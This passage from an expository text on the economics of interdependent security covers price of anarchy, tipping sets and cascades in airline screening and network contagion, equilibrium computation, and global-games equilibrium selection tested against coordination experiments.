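Kunreuther and Heal are therefore right that a larger network widens the range of prices with a trap, but we can infer little from this about whether the population could escape. When contagion is strong, a campaign for a product that protects only its user would have to persuade almost everybody to adopt it and keep using it. A product that also reduces transmission, even imperfectly, makes the critical mass easier to reach.

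### How much the equilibria cost

The *price of anarchy* measures how much a population loses because people choose separately. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that any combination of choices could achieve. A value of 1 means nothing is lost. The *price of stability* uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. The table gives average costs per person on the ten-contact network, with a loss of 1,000.

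| Protection and price | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | Lowest possible | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-risk-only, 5 | 993 | 5 | 5 | 199 | 1 |
| Partial, 450 | 993 | 628 | 450 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Strong, 350 | 350 | 350 | 300 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When protection covers only a person's own risk, all of the loss comes from failing to coordinate, because the best equilibrium is also the best possible result. With strong protection, there is only one equilibrium, and the loss comes from free riding. Partial protection has both problems. Getting past the critical mass saves each person 365, about two-thirds of the possible saving of 543, and the rest is lost to free riding.

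The price of anarchy for own-risk-only protection is so high because one infection can spread to almost everyone. It is about 99 on the large network, while Lelarge and Bolot's formula gives about 1.5 for two computers with the same risks and a price of 10.

On a large network, the problem remains even when direct attacks become rarer. Lelarge and Bolot show that as the direct risk approaches zero, the price of anarchy approaches *x*ℓ/*c*, where *x* is the share of people an epidemic reaches once it starts. This share is about 80% if each infected person would infect two others on average, and about 99% if each would infect five.

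Lelarge proves that a planner would choose more protection than people buy in equilibrium. The result holds with or without a critical mass. In the proof, one more person buys protection, starting from an equilibrium. The buyer's own gain just covers the price, so any gain to others is a net benefit to society.

A planner would not want less protection than an equilibrium provides, either. If some buyers dropped out, everybody else would be at greater risk. Those who dropped out would be no better off, since they had preferred buying to going without even when more people around them were protected.

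Strong protection at a price of 350 illustrates the theorem in a case without a trap. In equilibrium, 76% of people buy it. Total costs are lowest when about 83% do, because the epidemic then almost dies out and the average cost falls from 350 to 300. But at that level, protection is worth only about 60 to each buyer, so the additional buyers would be paying 350 mainly for other people's benefit.

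## Tipping sets and cascades

In a very large population, a critical mass is a share of the population, and it matters little who belongs to it. Airlines, however, are few and unequal. A carrier that transfers bags to every other airline affects the rest more than one that flies between two islands, so a regulator who wants to start adoption must decide which airlines to begin with. In *Supermodularity and Tipping*, Heal and Kunreuther recommend starting with the agents whose adoption most increases everyone else's gain from adopting. This advice is often good, but their proof has a gap, and the advice can fail when some agents are much harder to persuade than others.

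### Forcing some agents to adopt

Schelling described tipping as a process that unfolds over time, while Heal and Kunreuther define it using only equilibria. They start from a game in which nobody adopting and everybody adopting are both equilibria. A group is a *tipping set* if requiring its members to adopt, while everyone else remains free to choose, leaves everybody adopting as the only equilibrium.

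In the ten-agent game at a price of 70, any six agents form a tipping set and no five do, because protection is worth buying only once six others have it.

The definition also covers Schelling's neighbourhood. Suppose 100 residents each prefer to do what most of the others do, whether that is staying or moving away. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both equilibria. Any 50 residents who leave tip the remaining 50, because each of them sees 50 people gone and 49 still there.

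The definition leaves out time, but it matches the outcome of a process over time when choices are strategic complements. If only the forced group adopts at first and the others repeatedly choose their best replies, adoption rises to the lowest equilibrium of the restricted game. The group is therefore a tipping set exactly when this process ends with everyone adopting.

A tipping set can also lead to a worse equilibrium. On the street of ten houses, any seven households form a tipping set for alarms. Heal and Kunreuther note that their propositions hold regardless of which equilibrium is better. In *Social Reinforcement*, they relate this to the economist Avinash Dixit's idea of *entrapment*, in which people join a club because others have joined, even though the club's existence leaves them worse off.

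### How many agents it takes

The first proposition in *Supermodularity and Tipping* is that a tipping set always exists. The proof lines the agents up, has them adopt one at a time, and follows the net gain of someone who has not yet adopted. This starts below zero, because nobody adopting is an equilibrium, and ends above zero, because everybody adopting is one too. It must therefore change sign somewhere along the line, and the agents who have adopted by then make up the tipping set. (The change can come later for some agents than for others, so the set has to be large enough for the last of them.)

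A tipping set exists under a weak condition. If every agent strictly prefers to adopt when all the others do, then any *n* − 1 of the *n* agents tip the last one. *Social Reinforcement* calls such a set the trivial tipping set and asks when a smaller one exists.

An agent's *reluctance* is the amount it would lose by adopting when nobody else has, which is 70 − 38.7 = 31.3 in the ten-agent game. The least that one agent's adoption ever adds to another's gain is ε. Heal and Kunreuther show that any group of more than 1 + (highest reluctance)/ε agents is a tipping set. (The printed formula has the sign of the reluctance reversed.) In the ten-agent game ε is 4.3, so the formula gives nine agents, which is the trivial set. But six are enough, because later adopters add more than early ones. The first adds 4.3 to each other agent's gain and the sixth adds 7.3.

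Heal and Kunreuther conclude that a nontrivial tipping set exists once there are enough agents, but it may still be very large. Suppose the network in the ten-agent game grows, and each unprotected machine still has a 0.1 chance of passing a loss to any given other owner. An owner then buys protection only if at most three others lack it, whatever the size of the network, so the smallest tipping set has *n* − 4 members, or six out of 10 and 96 out of 100. If the total risk each machine poses to others instead stays fixed and is divided among more owners as the network grows, the smallest tipping set is 60 out of 100.

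### Which agents to choose

The second proposition is about the smallest tipping set and needs two assumptions. *Symmetry* means that an agent's adoption raises every other agent's gain by the same amount. *Independence* means that this amount does not depend on who else has adopted. Each agent then has a single marginal effect, which Heal and Kunreuther call its externality. An agent adopts if the marginal effects of the other adopters add up to more than its reluctance.

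Under the proposition's assumptions, the smallest tipping set consists of the agents with the largest marginal effects. Heal and Kunreuther apply the same reasoning to companies in which one division can ruin the others, as the Singapore futures office of Barings Bank did. They advise starting with the divisions that impose the largest expected losses on the rest.

Three agents are enough to show that the proposition is false as stated:

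| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal effect on each of the others | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reluctance | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.85 |
| Net gain if nobody else adopts | −0.5 | −1.8 | −1.85 |
| Net gain if both others adopt | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Nobody adopting and everybody adopting are both equilibria. Agent 1 has the largest marginal effect, but forcing it to adopt tips nobody, because it contributes 1.0 and the others need 1.8 and 1.85. Forcing agent 2 to adopt tips everyone, because its contribution of 0.9 is enough for agent 1, and together they contribute 1.9, which is enough for agent 3. Forcing agent 3 to adopt also tips everyone in the same way.

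The proof compares the combined marginal effects of the forced group with the reluctance of each agent outside it. Choosing the agents with the largest effects maximizes the combined effect, but the choice also determines which agents are left outside, and the proof does not account for this. Forcing agent 2 to adopt helps the regulator because agent 2 is hard to persuade and, once forced, no longer needs persuading.

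Ranking agents by marginal effect works if all agents are equally reluctant. If some group of three is a tipping set, the first outsider to follow does so because the group's marginal effects total more than the common reluctance. The three agents with the largest effects have a combined effect at least as large, so every outsider follows them at once.

*Social Reinforcement* repeats the proposition four years later and again assumes only symmetry and independence. Heal and Kunreuther add that both assumptions hold whenever payoffs depend on how many others adopt and not on who they are. The ten-agent game is also a counterexample to this claim, since its payoffs depend only on how many others adopt but an agent's marginal effect ranges from 4.3 to 10.

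One of the article's examples shows that agents' reluctance to join matters when choosing which one to force. Ten agents each choose whether to join something. Agent 1 gets 0.91 by staying out, agent 2 gets 1.82, and so on up to agent 10, who gets 9.1. Anyone who joins gets 1 for each other agent who has joined. Every agent has the same marginal effect, so ranking them by that effect gives a ten-way tie. But forcing agent 4 to join brings in only agents 1, 2 and 3, whereas forcing agent 10 brings in everyone.

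Heal and Kunreuther describe everybody joining as an equilibrium in this example, but agent 10 would get 9 by staying and 9.1 by leaving. Without the rule that keeps agent 10 in, agent 10 would leave, then agent 9, and so on until nobody remained. Replacing 0.91 with 0.895 makes universal joining an equilibrium. Agents 9 and 10 are then the only agents that can each tip all the others.

Large differences in reluctance are common in security. Heal and Kunreuther borrow an example from the computer scientist Michael Kearns, in which the staff of an organisation share a disk and a break-in through any one desktop can erase it. Employees who keep little of value on the disk have little reason to be careful. If all the desktops are equally dangerous to the disk, a mandatory rule should cover these employees first, because the others are more likely to follow voluntarily.

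### Three airlines

The airline game does not satisfy the independence assumption, although *Supermodularity and Tipping* uses it as the main application. In a general model from 2004, Kunreuther and Heal give an example with three airlines, each of which would lose 1,000 in an explosion. Airlines 1 and 2 have a direct risk of 10%, and each has a 10% chance of passing a bomb to each other airline. Airline 3 has a direct risk of 20% and a 30% chance of passing a bomb to each of the others. The gain from screening depends on who else screens:

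| | Cost of screening | Gain if nobody else screens | Gain if only airline 3 also screens | Gain if both others screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 | 85 | 63 | 90 | 100 |
| Airline 2 | 85 | 63 | 90 | 100 |
| Airline 3 | 200 | 162 | – | 200 |

If nobody screens, no airline has a reason to start. If a regulator makes airline 3 screen, each of the others gains 90 from screening, which is more than its cost, so both start. Airline 3 then breaks even on its own screening and has no reason to stop. Forcing airline 1 instead tips nobody, because airline 2 would gain only 70 and airline 3 only 180, both below cost. Airline 3 has both the largest marginal effect and the largest reluctance (38, compared with 22 for the others), so the example is consistent with the ranking but doesn't test it.

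Airline 3's screening adds 30 to airline 1's gain if airline 2 also screens but only 27 if it doesn't, so the effects of airlines 2 and 3 are not independent. This happens because each unscreened airline multiplies the others' gains by a fraction instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Taking logarithms of the gains makes the effects independent, because it turns the multiplication into addition.

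Write *p_j* for airline *j*'s direct risk, *c_j* for its cost and *q_k* for the chance that an unscreened airline *k* passes it a bomb. Airline *j* gains from screening if *p_j L*, multiplied by (1 − *q_k*) for every other airline *k* that does not screen, is greater than *c_j*. Taking logarithms, this becomes

sum of −ln(1 − *q_k*) over the other unscreened airlines < ln(*p_j L*/*c_j*).

The left side is the airline's exposure to the others, and the right side is the exposure it can tolerate. When airline 3 does not screen, it adds 0.357 to every other airline's exposure, while airlines 1 and 2 each add 0.105 when they do not screen. Airlines 1 and 2 can each tolerate 0.163, so each can tolerate the other's failure to screen but not airline 3's.

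In this form, the ranking works if all airlines have the same ratio of cost to direct loss. They can then all tolerate the same exposure, and forcing the airlines that spread the most risk to invest leaves the others with the least exposure. Even with logarithms, the ranking works only if each airline affects all the others equally. If an airline sends most of its transfer passengers to one partner, it affects that partner much more than the rest, and no single number describes its influence.

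The tipping set would be smaller if terrorists chose their targets. Kunreuther and Heal consider the case where an unscreened airline becomes more likely to be attacked as more of the others screen. This gives the remaining airlines a second reason to screen, as visible alarms did on the street of ten houses.

### Cascades

In a *cascade*, adoption spreads one agent at a time. Agent 1's adoption makes adoption agent 2's best reply, their joint adoption then brings in agent 3, and so on. According to the third proposition in *Supermodularity and Tipping*, each step requires the latest adopter's marginal effect to cover the next agent's remaining reluctance. In the three-agent counterexample, agent 3 starts with a reluctance of 1.85, which agent 2's adoption reduces to 0.95. Agent 1 then contributes 1.0, just enough to cover the rest.

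This proposition is correct, but it does little more than restate the definition of a cascade as an inequality. It is useful for checking particular cases. Cascades can also stop early, leaving an equilibrium in which some agents have adopted and others have not, as in Granovetter's example of a riot that ends with one rioter.

Raising airline 2's screening cost from 85 to 95 in the three-airline example produces a cascade. When airline 3 screens, airline 2's gain from screening rises to only 90, so it does not follow yet. Airline 1 does follow, because its cost is still 85. Airline 2 then faces no transferred risk, so its gain rises to 100 and it screens too.

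Cascades require agents to differ. If all agents in a symmetric, independent game are equally reluctant, the first adoption that persuades one agent who has not yet invested persuades all of them, so the rest invest together. This is a problem for the ranking rule, because assuming equal reluctance fixes the rule but also rules out cascades.

In *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, Kearns and Ortiz simulated tipping with data on 35,362 airline reservations made on 26 August 2002 for flights on 122 carriers. They assumed that dangerous bags move between carriers in proportion to passengers. The data contained nothing on bombs or screening costs, so they set the direct risk at 1% for every carrier and the cost of screening at 0.9% of the loss from a bomb. At these values, a carrier screens if its risk of receiving a bomb from the others is below 10%.

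Each simulated carrier began with a random level of investment and adjusted it step by step in whichever direction lowered its expected cost. The 89 smallest carriers all moved to full screening, and the 13 largest moved to none because so many bags reached them from elsewhere. Carriers in between moved to full screening in some cases and to none in others. When Kearns and Ortiz held the three largest carriers at full screening, all the others ended up screening too. Some did so in a cascade; the fifth-largest carrier, for example, first settled on no screening and switched to full screening only after several others had.

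Since 89 carriers screened without any help, the three largest tipped at most 30 others. The result also depends on the assumed cost. If screening had cost more than 1% of the loss, no carrier would have had a reason to screen, even if all the others did. Like airline 3, the largest carriers probably have large marginal effects but are also highly reluctant to screen, because they send and receive the most bags.

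### The smallest group and the cheapest

Kunreuther and Heal define a *critical coalition* as a group whose adoption immediately makes adopting worthwhile for every outsider. This is stricter than the requirement for a tipping set, which may rely on a cascade. When airline 2's screening cost is 95, airline 3 alone is a tipping set but not a critical coalition. A *minimum* critical coalition is one with the fewest members, but a regulator who pays airlines to screen also cares about the group's cost.

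They measure a coalition's cost as the sum of its members' reluctances, since a member that expects to adopt alone needs at least the amount of its own reluctance to do so. They prove that the cheapest critical coalition is also a minimum critical coalition. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling Interdependent Risks*, repeat the claim and conclude that there is no cheaper way to reach the better equilibrium.

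The smallest critical coalition is the cheapest if all agents have the same reluctance, because each member then costs the same, but this is not true in general. Suppose three agents have marginal effects of 10, 3 and 3 and reluctances of 4, 1 and 1. Agent 1 alone is a critical coalition and costs 4. Agents 2 and 3 together are also a critical coalition, since their combined effect of 6 exceeds agent 1's reluctance, and they cost only 2. If the regulator can wait for a cascade, it only has to pay agent 2, which costs 1. Agent 3 then follows, and agent 1 follows after that.

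According to the proof, if the cheapest coalition were not a minimum one, some member could drop out, which would make it cheaper still. This shows that a cheapest coalition has no unnecessary members, but a smaller coalition made up of different people may still exist.

Kunreuther and Heal also state that the minimum coalition is unique if all the marginal effects are different. This is false even when all agents are equally reluctant. If the effects are 10, 9 and 1 and every agent's reluctance is 8, agent 1 alone is a critical coalition, and so is agent 2 alone.

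### Spreading between neighbours

Many agents are exposed only to a few others. In a ring of 1,000 computers, for example, each might exchange files only with its two neighbours. Suppose protection removes a direct risk worth 100 but does not stop losses caused by neighbours, and each unprotected neighbour causes a loss with probability 0.3. Protection is then worth 49 if neither neighbour has it, 70 if one does and 100 if both do.

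At any price between 49 and 100, nobody buying and everybody buying are both equilibria, but the size of the smallest tipping set depends on the price. At 65, an owner will buy once one neighbour has protection, so forcing a single owner to buy tips the whole ring. At 80, an owner will buy only once both neighbours have protection. Two adjacent owners without protection would then never buy, so the forced group must include at least one of every adjacent pair, which takes 500 computers.

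Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, studies this kind of spread in an infinite population. Each person has a limited number of neighbours and adopts if at least a share *q* of them have adopted. The network's *contagion threshold* is the highest *q* at which some finite group can start adoption that reaches everyone. Morris calculates it for several networks:

| Network | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|
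| A line, with two neighbours each | 1/2 |
| A square grid, with four neighbours each | 1/4 |
| The same grid with diagonal links, eight neighbours each | 3/8 |
| Teams of nine in a row, each member also linked to one person in each adjacent team | 1/10 |
| A hierarchy in which everyone has nine subordinates | 1/10 |

No network has a threshold above one half. If people need more than half their neighbours to adopt first, each new adopter has more links to adopters than to non-adopters. Every adoption therefore reduces the number of links between the two groups. A finite starting group has only finitely many such links, so the spread must stop. In the ten-agent game, an agent needs six of the nine others, or two-thirds, to adopt first. No finite group could tip an infinite network in which every agent had nine neighbours and the same requirement.

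Extra links can make spreading easier. Adding diagonal links to the grid raises the threshold from 1/4 to 3/8, because a person's neighbours then tend to be one another's neighbours. Morris finds that the threshold is close to one half when the number of people within a given number of steps grows slowly and the network looks much the same everywhere.

Close-knit groups can stop a cascade. Morris calls a group *p-cohesive* if every member has at least a share *p* of their neighbours inside it. If people adopt protection only once at least a share *q* of their neighbours have, a group whose members all have more than 1 − *q* of their neighbours inside it will stay unprotected unless someone forces a member to adopt. A tipping set must therefore include someone from every such group. Any set that does is a tipping set, because if adoption stopped early, the people left out would form such a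 group with no member in the set.

### Computing equilibria

For games of complements, finding one equilibrium is quick. The method of Kearns and Ortiz first checks whether everybody investing or nobody investing is an equilibrium. If neither is, some agents have a dominant strategy. The method fixes their choices and repeats the check on the remaining agents. Each of the at most *n* rounds examines at most *n* agents, so the work grows with *n*². Chan and Ortiz obtain the same speed for partial protection, provided every agent is a follower, by using repeated best replies that start with nobody investing.

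Finding an equilibrium with particular features is much harder. For example, an analyst may know that certain airlines screen and certain others do not, and want to know whether any equilibrium fits. Kearns and Ortiz proved that this problem is *NP-complete*, meaning that a proposed answer is easy to check but no known method is fast in every case. This holds even if all transfer risks are equal and each agent can directly affect at most three others. The problem is hard because the known investors need enough investing neighbours to keep them investing, but the known non-investors must not have so many that they would invest too. If the analyst knows only that certain airlines screen, the problem is easy, because it is enough to check the highest equilibrium.

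It is also easy to test whether a given group is a tipping set. The test fixes the choices of the group's members, who do not have to be making best replies, so the upward run of best replies is enough to give the answer. Finding the smallest tipping set takes longer if the analyst has to test one group after another, since the 122 airlines contain 295,240 groups of three alone.

The task is simpler when each agent poses the same risk to all the others. Kearns and Ortiz can then find all the equilibria efficiently, because every investor in an equilibrium has a lower ratio of cost to direct loss than every non-investor. But if followers and free riders share a network, Chan and Ortiz show that it is NP-complete to decide whether an equilibrium without randomising exists. For example, three free riders in a ring have no such equilibrium if each faces a risk only from the one before it and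 invests only when that one does not, because investors and non-investors would have to alternate, which is impossible with three.

Neural networks can now replace some of these calculations. *BRAID* (Nowrouzi, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained one to predict the equilibrium of a security game from its costs and links. The neural network was up to 43 times faster than repeated best replies, with average errors below 2%. Agents in these games choose how much effort to make and do less when their neighbours do more, so efforts are strategic substitutes. In tests on 100 games at each network size, each game reached the same equilibrium from all eleven starting points. A game with a tipping set has at least two equilibria for the same costs and links, so a solver that returns a single answer would also need a rule for choosing between them.

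## Which equilibrium people settle on

In the two-airline game, both airlines prefer the equilibrium in which both screen, but they may not reach it. Each must choose before it knows what the other will do, and an airline that screens when the other doesn't gets the worst result in the game.

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, illustrate the difficulty with a bet. A person who accepts it wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. It is an equilibrium for both to accept, and no other outcome is better for either of them, but accepting makes sense only for someone at least 90% sure the stranger will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

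### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of ranking equilibria. An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if every player does better in it than in any other equilibrium. It is *risk-dominant* if it is the safer choice for players who are unsure what the others will do. When two identical players have two options each, the risk-dominant option is the best choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either.

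Screening saves an airline 200 if its partner also screens and 120 if its partner does not. If the partner is equally likely to do either, the average saving is 160, so screening is risk-dominant only if it costs less than 160.

| Cost of screening | How sure an airline must be that its partner will screen | Risk-dominant choice |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12.5% | Screen |
| 150 | 37.5% | Screen |
| 160 | 50% | Neither |
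| 180 | 75% | Do not screen |
| 195 | 94% | Do not screen |

Both airlines screening is a payoff-dominant equilibrium at every cost in the table, and remains one up to a cost of 200. Between 160 and 200, screening is the riskier choice for each airline, even though both are better off if both screen. In general, screening stops being the safer choice at a cost of *pL*(1 − *q*/2), which falls as the transferred risk rises.

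Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance. The usual argument is that players know they would agree on the better equilibrium if they could talk, so they can reach it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one person.

An even more cautious player might compare only the worst case of each choice. Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, credits this test to the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil. The test picks the *secure* equilibrium. An airline that uses it will never screen if screening costs more than 120, because its worst case is then better without screening.

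### A small uncertainty about costs

Risk dominance assumes that each player thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option, which seems arbitrary. *Global games* provide a reason for this assumption. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possibilities, and each player observes them with a separate small error. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved that in two-player games with two options, players who rule out dominated choices must pick the risk-dominant option as the errors shrink towards zero.

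Suppose that screening costs both airlines the same amount, but each has only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of it. Before making an estimate, neither has any idea whether the cost is high or low. The argument then goes as follows:

1. An airline whose estimate is above 200 does not screen, whatever its partner does.
2. An airline whose estimate is exactly 200 thinks there is an even chance that its partner's estimate is higher. Its partner therefore screens with a probability of at most one half, so screening saves at most 160 on average. The airline does not screen, and neither does one whose estimate is slightly below 200.
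3. The limit above which nobody screens is now lower, and an airline whose estimate is at the new limit can reason in the same way. The limit keeps falling until it reaches 160.
4. An airline whose estimate is below 120 always screens. One whose estimate is at this lower limit expects its partner to screen with a probability of at least one half, which makes screening worth at least 160. The lower limit therefore rises until it also reaches 160.

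Each airline screens if its estimate is below 160 and does not screen if it is above. The coordination range from 120 to 200 no longer has two equilibria.

The argument holds whatever the size of the errors. An airline that estimates the cost at 165 can be certain that the true cost is below 200, and that its partner knows this too. But after enough steps of reasoning about what each airline thinks the other thinks, it can't rule out a belief that the cost is above 200. The possibility of a cost at which nobody would screen therefore affects decisions even when the actual cost is much lower.

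### Ten agents and a large population

With more than two players, an agent has to consider how many of the others will invest. Van Damme and Carlsson show that an agent whose estimate is exactly at the limit should treat every number as equally likely, because its error is equally likely to have any rank in the group, from smallest to largest. In the ten-agent game, the others with lower estimates will invest, and there are equally likely to be any number of them from zero to nine.

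The ten possible gains run from 38.7 to 100 and average 65.1. Everybody invests at a cost of 65. At a cost of 70 nobody does, even though everyone would be far better off if all ten invested.

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, extend the result to very large populations, where people consider each share of adopters equally likely. They call this belief *Laplacian*, after Laplace, who proposed treating unknown possibilities as equally probable. They point out that people can make the same choice without working through the whole chain of reasoning, by estimating the costs, treating every share of adopters as equally likely, and picking the better option.

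On the highly contagious network with ten contacts per person, people with Laplacian beliefs don't buy own-risk-only protection at prices above about 0.07, even though universal adoption is an equilibrium at any price up to 10. Protection is worth only 0.07 unless almost everyone has it, so its average value over all levels of adoption, which these people treat as equally likely, is also about 0.07.

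The same rule can keep people out of a bad equilibrium. On the street of ten houses, the average gain from a burglar alarm is 283. At a price of 300, the households buy no alarms, which is the better outcome for them. At 250, they all buy alarms and are worse off than if none had. The rule depends only on what people gain by adopting, not on how their choices affect everyone else.

Other ways of extending risk dominance to larger groups give different answers. Van Damme and Carlsson compare their rule with three others, which differ in what an agent believes about the rest of the group. For the ten-agent game they give these limits:

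| Rule | What an agent believes about the other nine | Agents invest if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|
| Werner Güth | All nine will do the same thing, with even odds on which | 69.4 |
| Harsanyi and Selten | Each of the nine is separately guessing whether everyone else will invest or nobody will | 66.2 |
| Van Damme and Carlsson | Every number of investors is equally likely | 65.1 |
| Güth and Kalkofen | Each of the nine tosses a coin | 63.0 |

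All four rules predict that everybody invests at a cost of 60 and nobody does at 70. They disagree at costs in between, so the prediction at 66 depends on which theory of beliefs is right. With two players, all four give the same limit.

### Objections to global games

The result depends on what people are uncertain about. In Van Damme and Carlsson's main model, all the players estimate the same number. They also consider a game in which each player has a small, separate chance of finding the safe option more attractive. In the ten-agent game, this would correspond to each owner having an independent 1% chance of finding protection useless. The other owners would still gain 99.1 from protection if they expected everyone else to buy it whenever it was useful, so they would buy at a cost of 70. It would also remain an equilibrium for nobody to buy. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the right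 kind of uncertainty to assume depends on the situation.

Public information can also bring back several equilibria. Suppose a trade body publishes an estimate of screening costs that is much more accurate than the airlines' own. Both airlines will then rely mainly on the published estimate, and each will know that the other does too. An airline whose own estimate is at the limit no longer thinks its partner's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so the chain of elimination can stop early. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list this among recent criticisms of the approach and note that a single equilibrium depends on how accurate private information is compared with public information. Market prices are a particular problem because they are public and reflect what many people believe.

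In security, the objection is strongest for things everyone can see, such as a product's price or the number of firms that have installed it. It is weaker for the risk of an attack, which each firm estimates partly from its own records. Even if several equilibria return, the theory may still be useful. *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2013) shows that some predictions hold in every equilibrium of such games, and that models in which everyone knows the payoffs cannot produce these predictions.

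### Weakest-link experiments

In a coordination experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), each person in a group picked a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. The payoff in dollars was 0.60, plus 0.20 times the lowest number anyone in the group picked, minus 0.10 times the person's own number. If everyone picked 7, each earned $1.30. If everyone picked 1, each earned $0.70. Someone who picked 7 when another person picked 1 earned only $0.10.

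Everyone picking the same number is an equilibrium for any number, and everyone does better when that number is higher. Picking 7 instead of 1 gains a player 60 cents if everyone else picks 7 and loses 60 cents if anyone else picks 1, so between these two choices, 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will pick it. In a group of 15, if each of the other 14 players independently has a 95% chance of picking 7, the chance that they all do is only 49%, which is too low.

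Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds. According to Crawford's *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (1997), 31% of the players chose 7 in the first round and 2% chose 1. The lowest number in a group was never above 4, and after the third round it was 1 in all seven groups.

Smaller groups did much better. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, combined the results of several experiments with versions of this game:

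| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 in round five | Lowest choice was 1 in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The theory of global games predicts this pattern reasonably well. If a player thinks every possible number of others picking 7 is equally likely, the chance that all of them do is one half in a pair, one third in a group of three and one fifteenth in a group of 15. A player needs at least an even chance to pick 7. Only a pair reaches it, and there the theory favors neither 7 nor 1. The pairs in the table also kept the same partner throughout, which gave them a reason to start high and build trust. Crawford reports that when Van Huyck and his colleagues matched people with a new partner each round, choices settled very slowly and showed little or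 no trend.

The theory is much worse at predicting the first round, when hardly anyone in the large groups made the risk-dominant choice. Crawford's explanation is that people start with different guesses and then adjust towards the lowest choice they have just seen. The lowest of 15 varied choices is well below a typical one, so each adjustment pulls the group down. When payoffs depended on the group's median choice instead, this downward pull was absent, and groups of nine settled at their initial median. Where a group starts therefore matters more when security depends on what most people do than when it depends on the weakest link.

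### Experiments with security losses

In the weakest-link game, players are uncertain about each other's choices but face no risk of accidents. *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats* (Hess, Holt and Smith, 2007) added the chance of a security breach. Investing was profitable only if others invested too, and each investment also helped players who had not invested. Coordination failures were pervasive when players chose at the same time. Players coordinated better when they could decide who moved first. They also reached the secure equilibrium more often when their own investment could prevent the largest threat they faced.

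Hess and colleagues relate these results to the game's *potential function*, a single number that rises by exactly as much as a player gains from changing its choice. For identical agents who either invest or don't, it is the sum of the gains as agents invest one after another, minus their costs. In the ten-agent game, the gains add up to 651 and the costs to 700, so the function is higher when nobody invests than when everyone does. Dividing both totals by ten gives the average gain of 65.1 and the cost of 70 compared earlier, so for such agents the equilibrium with the higher potential is always the one selected in the global game.

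Shafran divided 95 students into 15 groups. In each of 15 rounds, a player received 30 cents and risked losing 24. Protection cost 4 cents in the basic version. In a group of seven, an unprotected player's chance of a loss was 40% if nobody else had protection and 28% if all six others did. The corresponding chances for a protected player were 38% and 8%. So protection was worth buying only if at least five of the six others bought it.

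Two other versions tested policies. In one, a subsidy halved the price for everyone. In the other, Shafran treated two of the seven players as if they had received free protection, which left five people deciding at the full price.

| | Basic version | Half price for everyone | Free protection for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to a deciding player | 4 cents | 2 cents | 4 cents |
| Other deciding players who must buy to make it worthwhile | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
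| Average gain if every number of other buyers is equally likely | 2.6 cents | 2.6 cents | 3.4 cents |
| Share of choices for protection | about 37% | 63% | 43% |

The half-price version was the only one where the average gain exceeded the price, and the only one where most choices were for protection. This fits the global-game rule, but the experiment is not a strong test of it, since a lower price would probably raise purchases under any theory. The half-price subsidy produced 50 protective choices per dollar and free protection for two produced 52, counting the two free units in each round. The difference was not statistically significant.

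The groups rarely reached either equilibrium. All players made the same choice in only about 3% of the first 15 rounds. If they had chosen independently, with the frequencies in the table, they would have done so in about 5%, so there is no sign that the groups were coordinating.

Ten of the groups then played a simpler matching game with the same expected payoffs. Protection was free, but Shafran raised the chance of a loss with protection to compensate, so players only had to choose the option with the lower risk. Groups reached an equilibrium in 10 of 100 rounds, and in 4 of 100 when they returned to the original game. Having to weigh a certain cost against an uncertain loss therefore made coordination harder, though groups usually failed to coordinate even in the simpler game.

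Random losses may have added to the difficulty. Unprotected players who had just suffered a loss were about nine percentage points more likely to buy protection in the next round than those who had not. Whether protection would have been the best reply to the others' last choices had no detectable effect, although the learning theories that lead to an equilibrium assume that people do respond to what others did. In experiments with the social-dilemma version of the game, Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues found in *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2007) that being able to learn about a partner's choices affected investment even more than the randomness of losses did.

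### Talking and leading

Morris and Shin explain why communication may fail to solve a coordination problem in security. If one person's investment benefits others even when they don't invest, everyone wants to persuade the others to invest, including those who don't plan to do so themselves. A claim that investing is worthwhile therefore loses credibility. An airline that does not screen still saves 320 if its partner screens, so it would gain by encouraging its partner to screen regardless of its own plans.

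Experiments show that the form of communication matters. In a study by Blume and Ortmann, groups of nine played the weakest-link game for eight rounds, and everyone announced an intended choice before each round. Announcements raised average payoffs, but only one of eight groups had everyone choose 7 in every round.

Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2011), in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, tested an outsider's recommendation. In a weakest-link game with 210 students, each player received a sheet advising everyone to choose the highest number. This worked in groups that stayed together, provided that the experimenter also read the message aloud, so that all the players knew the others had heard it. When players changed groups every round, coordination required a bonus as well as the advice.

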